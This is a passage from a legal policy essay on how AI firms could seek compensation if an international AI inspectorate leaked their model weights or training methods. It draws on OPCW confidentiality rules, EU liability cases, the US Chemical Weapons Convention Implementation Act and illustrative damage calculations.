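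A taking must also be the government's own act. A hacker who steals weights from a federal server does not take them for public use, and an official who leaks them unlawfully generally doesn't either. Compensation for takings is therefore better suited to an authorised transfer to an inspectorate than to a leak.

Courts also normally won't stop the government from lawfully taking property if the owner can sue for compensation. The firm would have to let the transfer happen and then prove what its secret had been worth.

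### Claims against the European Union

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to make good any damage that its institutions or staff cause in the performance of their duties. A firm must prove three things:

1. The institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals or companies.
2. The firm suffered actual damage.
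3. The breach directly caused that damage.

The most famous case about confidentiality is *Adams v Commission* (1985). In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the European Commission that his employer was breaking competition law in the vitamin market. He supplied internal documents and asked the Commission to keep his name secret. The Commission later gave Roche copies of some of the documents, which helped the company identify him. A lawyer for Roche told the Commission that the company was considering criminal proceedings against the informant, but the Commission did not try to warn Adams.

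Swiss police arrested him at the border on 31 December 1974. His wife killed herself while he was in custody, and a Swiss court later convicted him of economic espionage.

The Court of Justice held the Commission liable but ordered it to pay only half of the damage, because Adams had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him and had returned to Switzerland without asking how it had used them. An AI firm might likewise lose part of its compensation if it submitted a training log without pointing out the most revealing lines.

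The ruling also helps people who learn of a leak late. Claims against the EU normally expire after five years, but the Court refused to apply that limit to Adams because he was late to discover what the Commission had done.

Suing after a theft would be harder. If hackers stole the example firm's weights from the Commission, the firm would have to show a serious breach of the duty to have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity. The Commission could defend a wide range of choices under that wording. If a national authority lost the weights, the firm would normally have to sue the member state in that country's courts.

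A firm may not know which body leaked its information. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Kočner v Europol* (2024). Europol, the EU's police agency, had extracted messages from a Slovak businessman's phones for the Slovak police, and some of them reached the press. The Court awarded him €2,000 and held Europol and Slovakia jointly liable, so he did not have to prove which of them had leaked the messages.

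The Court relied on a special rule in Europol's founding law, and the AI Act has no equivalent. Such a rule would be valuable under a treaty that passes information along a chain, where the firm, the national authority, the inspectorate and several governments might all have held the same file.

### Why a firm can't sue the OPCW

International organisations generally have immunity from national courts, which keeps any one member's judges from controlling them. The OPCW has this immunity, and under its Confidentiality Annex it is also not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. A court that ignored the immunity would still face a treaty provision that rules out a firm's claim against the organisation.

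The European Court of Human Rights has treated whether claimants have another reasonable remedy as an important factor in deciding if such immunity is acceptable. OPCW employees can take claims to the tribunal that heard Whelan's case, but companies have no such remedy. A company that challenged the immunity on this ground might still lose, because in 2013 the court upheld the United Nations' immunity against claims by relatives of people killed in Srebrenica, who had no other remedy either.

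The OPCW's staff have immunity too. Its Director-General can waive it only if an individual is responsible for a serious breach that has caused damage. A national court could then try the person. If the Director-General does not waive immunity, the OPCW can discipline current employees, but it can only censure former ones, refuse to rehire them or withhold financial entitlements. Neither a trial nor these penalties would compensate the company whose secrets leaked.

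The US Senate approved the Convention in 1997 with a provision to withhold American funding unless the OPCW waived the immunity of anyone who misappropriated business secrets, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's advice to industry from that year. The lawyers still expected the available remedies to be costly and to fall short of full compensation.

### The Confidentiality Commission

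The Convention provides for a Confidentiality Commission to settle disputes about leaks. Member states appoint its 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, for their expertise in fields such as dispute resolution, data security and the chemical industry.

The commission considers disputes between a member state and the OPCW. Two states can also choose to bring a dispute to it, and the OPCW's full membership can refer others. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it reports on the facts and makes non-binding recommendations for further steps. It can issue a binding decision only if two states in a dispute agree to this in advance.

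A company can't bring a case itself. The example firm would have to persuade its government to complain to the Director-General and, if the government was dissatisfied with the result of the investigation, to go to the commission. The government might refuse for diplomatic reasons. Even a favourable report would not entitle the firm to compensation, which the OPCW's policy leaves to the member states.

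The commission does not appear ever to have heard a dispute. It has to report each year how many it has resolved, so a completed case should be easy to notice. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the OPCW has kept chemical companies' secrets safe. Companies can't approach the commission and states can ignore its findings, so it would probably have few cases even if secrets had leaked.

### The American law that lets companies claim

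The Convention leaves compensation to national law, so its effect on companies varies by country. In *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, Tanzman and Kellman (2000) advised governments on the laws they needed. They found that most countries set fines or prison terms for companies that failed to report, including up to five years in prison in Canada. They argued that a duty to report is "merely hortatory" without a penalty. The same is true of a duty to keep the reports secret, and their suggested protections include penalties for wrongful disclosure.

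The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 exempts confidential business information that the government obtains under the Convention from public-records requests. The government can still send it to the OPCW as the Convention requires, give it to congressional committees and use it to enforce the law. It can also disclose the information in the national interest, but it normally has to give the company 30 days' notice first, and a hearing if the company objects.

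Under the 1998 act, an American official who knowingly and willfully makes a prohibited disclosure faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The 1998 act expressly covers former officials and extends its secrecy rules to OPCW staff. However, an inspector would have immunity unless the Director-General waived it.

The act's most unusual feature is a claim against the US government for what foreign inspectors do. Suppose an inspector copies a secret process at a plant in Texas and the company believes that a competitor now has it:

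1. The company tells the US national authority that it intends to sue, at least a year before filing its claim.
2. During that year, the government seeks redress through diplomacy and other means.
3. The company sues the government in the Court of Federal Claims. It must present enough initial evidence that an inspector or OPCW official disclosed or took its information without authorisation.
4. If it succeeds, the government has to disprove the claim.

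The shift in the burden of proof matters because a company can rarely see what happened inside the OPCW. The judge also considers how valuable the information was, how easily others could have obtained it, and whether similar technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. Companies can bring separate claims in the ordinary federal courts for wrongs by American or OPCW officials. The government can then try to recover what it paid, for instance from a foreign state that directed the inspector. The act also provides for sanctions against foreigners who help to leak American secrets.

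No company seems to have won compensation under these provisions, so nobody knows how generous the courts would be. In AI, a rival's similar model would not show that an inspector had leaked anything, because competitors regularly produce comparable models within months anyway.

The act also concentrates on officials and inspectors. The following table applies the main routes to three ways in which the example firm might lose its data recipe:

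| Route | The body sends it to another government under a law | An official leaks it to a competitor | Hackers steal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US law | Compensation if the transfer breaks a statutory promise | Difficult if the official acted for personal profit | The firm must prove carelessness and overcome the protection for policy choices |
| EU law | Claim only if the transfer seriously breaches a protective rule | Claim if the official was performing their duties | Claim only for a serious security failure |
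| OPCW rules | No claim for the firm | No claim for the firm | No claim for the firm |
| US Chemical Weapons Convention act | No clear claim if the Convention authorises the transfer | Claim against the United States | Uncertain, unless an official's act or omission made the theft possible |

If an AI treaty copied the American act, Congress should also cover thefts from the inspectorate and leaks by other member states, the two risks closest to what Russia did at the OPCW.

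### What would leaked weights be worth?

A court could start with the cost of training the model, but the firm still has the model after a leak. Lost profit is a better measure. Suppose the example firm earns a profit of $250 million a month from its model, and an equally good model will be free to download in four months. If the leak puts the weights on the internet and the firm loses 60% of its profit until then:

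$250 million × 0.6 × 4 = $600 million

If the weights reach only one competitor, which takes a tenth of the profit:

$250 million × 0.1 × 4 = $100 million

These figures are invented, and many of the figures in a real case would be rough estimates. The firm and the government would disagree about how many customers had left because of the leak, and small changes in that estimate would change the result by hundreds of millions.

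For the data recipe, a court could look at what the thief saved. At the rate of progress that held until 2023, a competitor whose methods are eight months behind needs about twice as much computing for the same result. If a training run costs $200 million with the stolen recipe, it would cost about $400 million without it, so the competitor saves about $200 million on that run and may save more on the next.

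A settlement from the car industry suggests that such sums are realistic. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million to end a lawsuit over Waymo's self-driving car secrets. The OPCW's annual budget is below €100 million. An AI inspectorate with a budget that size could not use its own funds to pay for one serious leak, so member states would have to guarantee the money or share the cost.

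Compensation for the firm would also not cover the harm to others. If criminals used the stolen model to attack hospitals, the firm's lost profit would not reflect the hospitals' losses.

### Could a court contain the damage?

A court can help a firm most when the secret has reached one identifiable competitor within the court's jurisdiction. It can order the competitor to return the files, forbid it to use them and keep an engineer away from a project. Long before the trial in the Waymo case, a judge barred the engineer accused of taking the files from working on Uber's laser sensors.

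Such an order works less well for training methods, because the competitor's engineers can't forget what they have read. The court would have to decide whether a later improvement came from the stolen method or from the engineers' own work.

Once weights are on the internet, a court order can remove them from websites that comply, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. Meta sent takedown requests after its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, but copies continued to circulate. A judge in California also has little power over a laboratory in another country, particularly if that country's government arranged the theft.

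When a leak exposes unpatched flaws, the firm's engineers can contain the damage better than any court, provided they know about the leak. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent in one business day. If a firm had to wait 146 days for a letter telling it about the leak, as the chemical companies did, attackers could use the list of flaws for almost five months.
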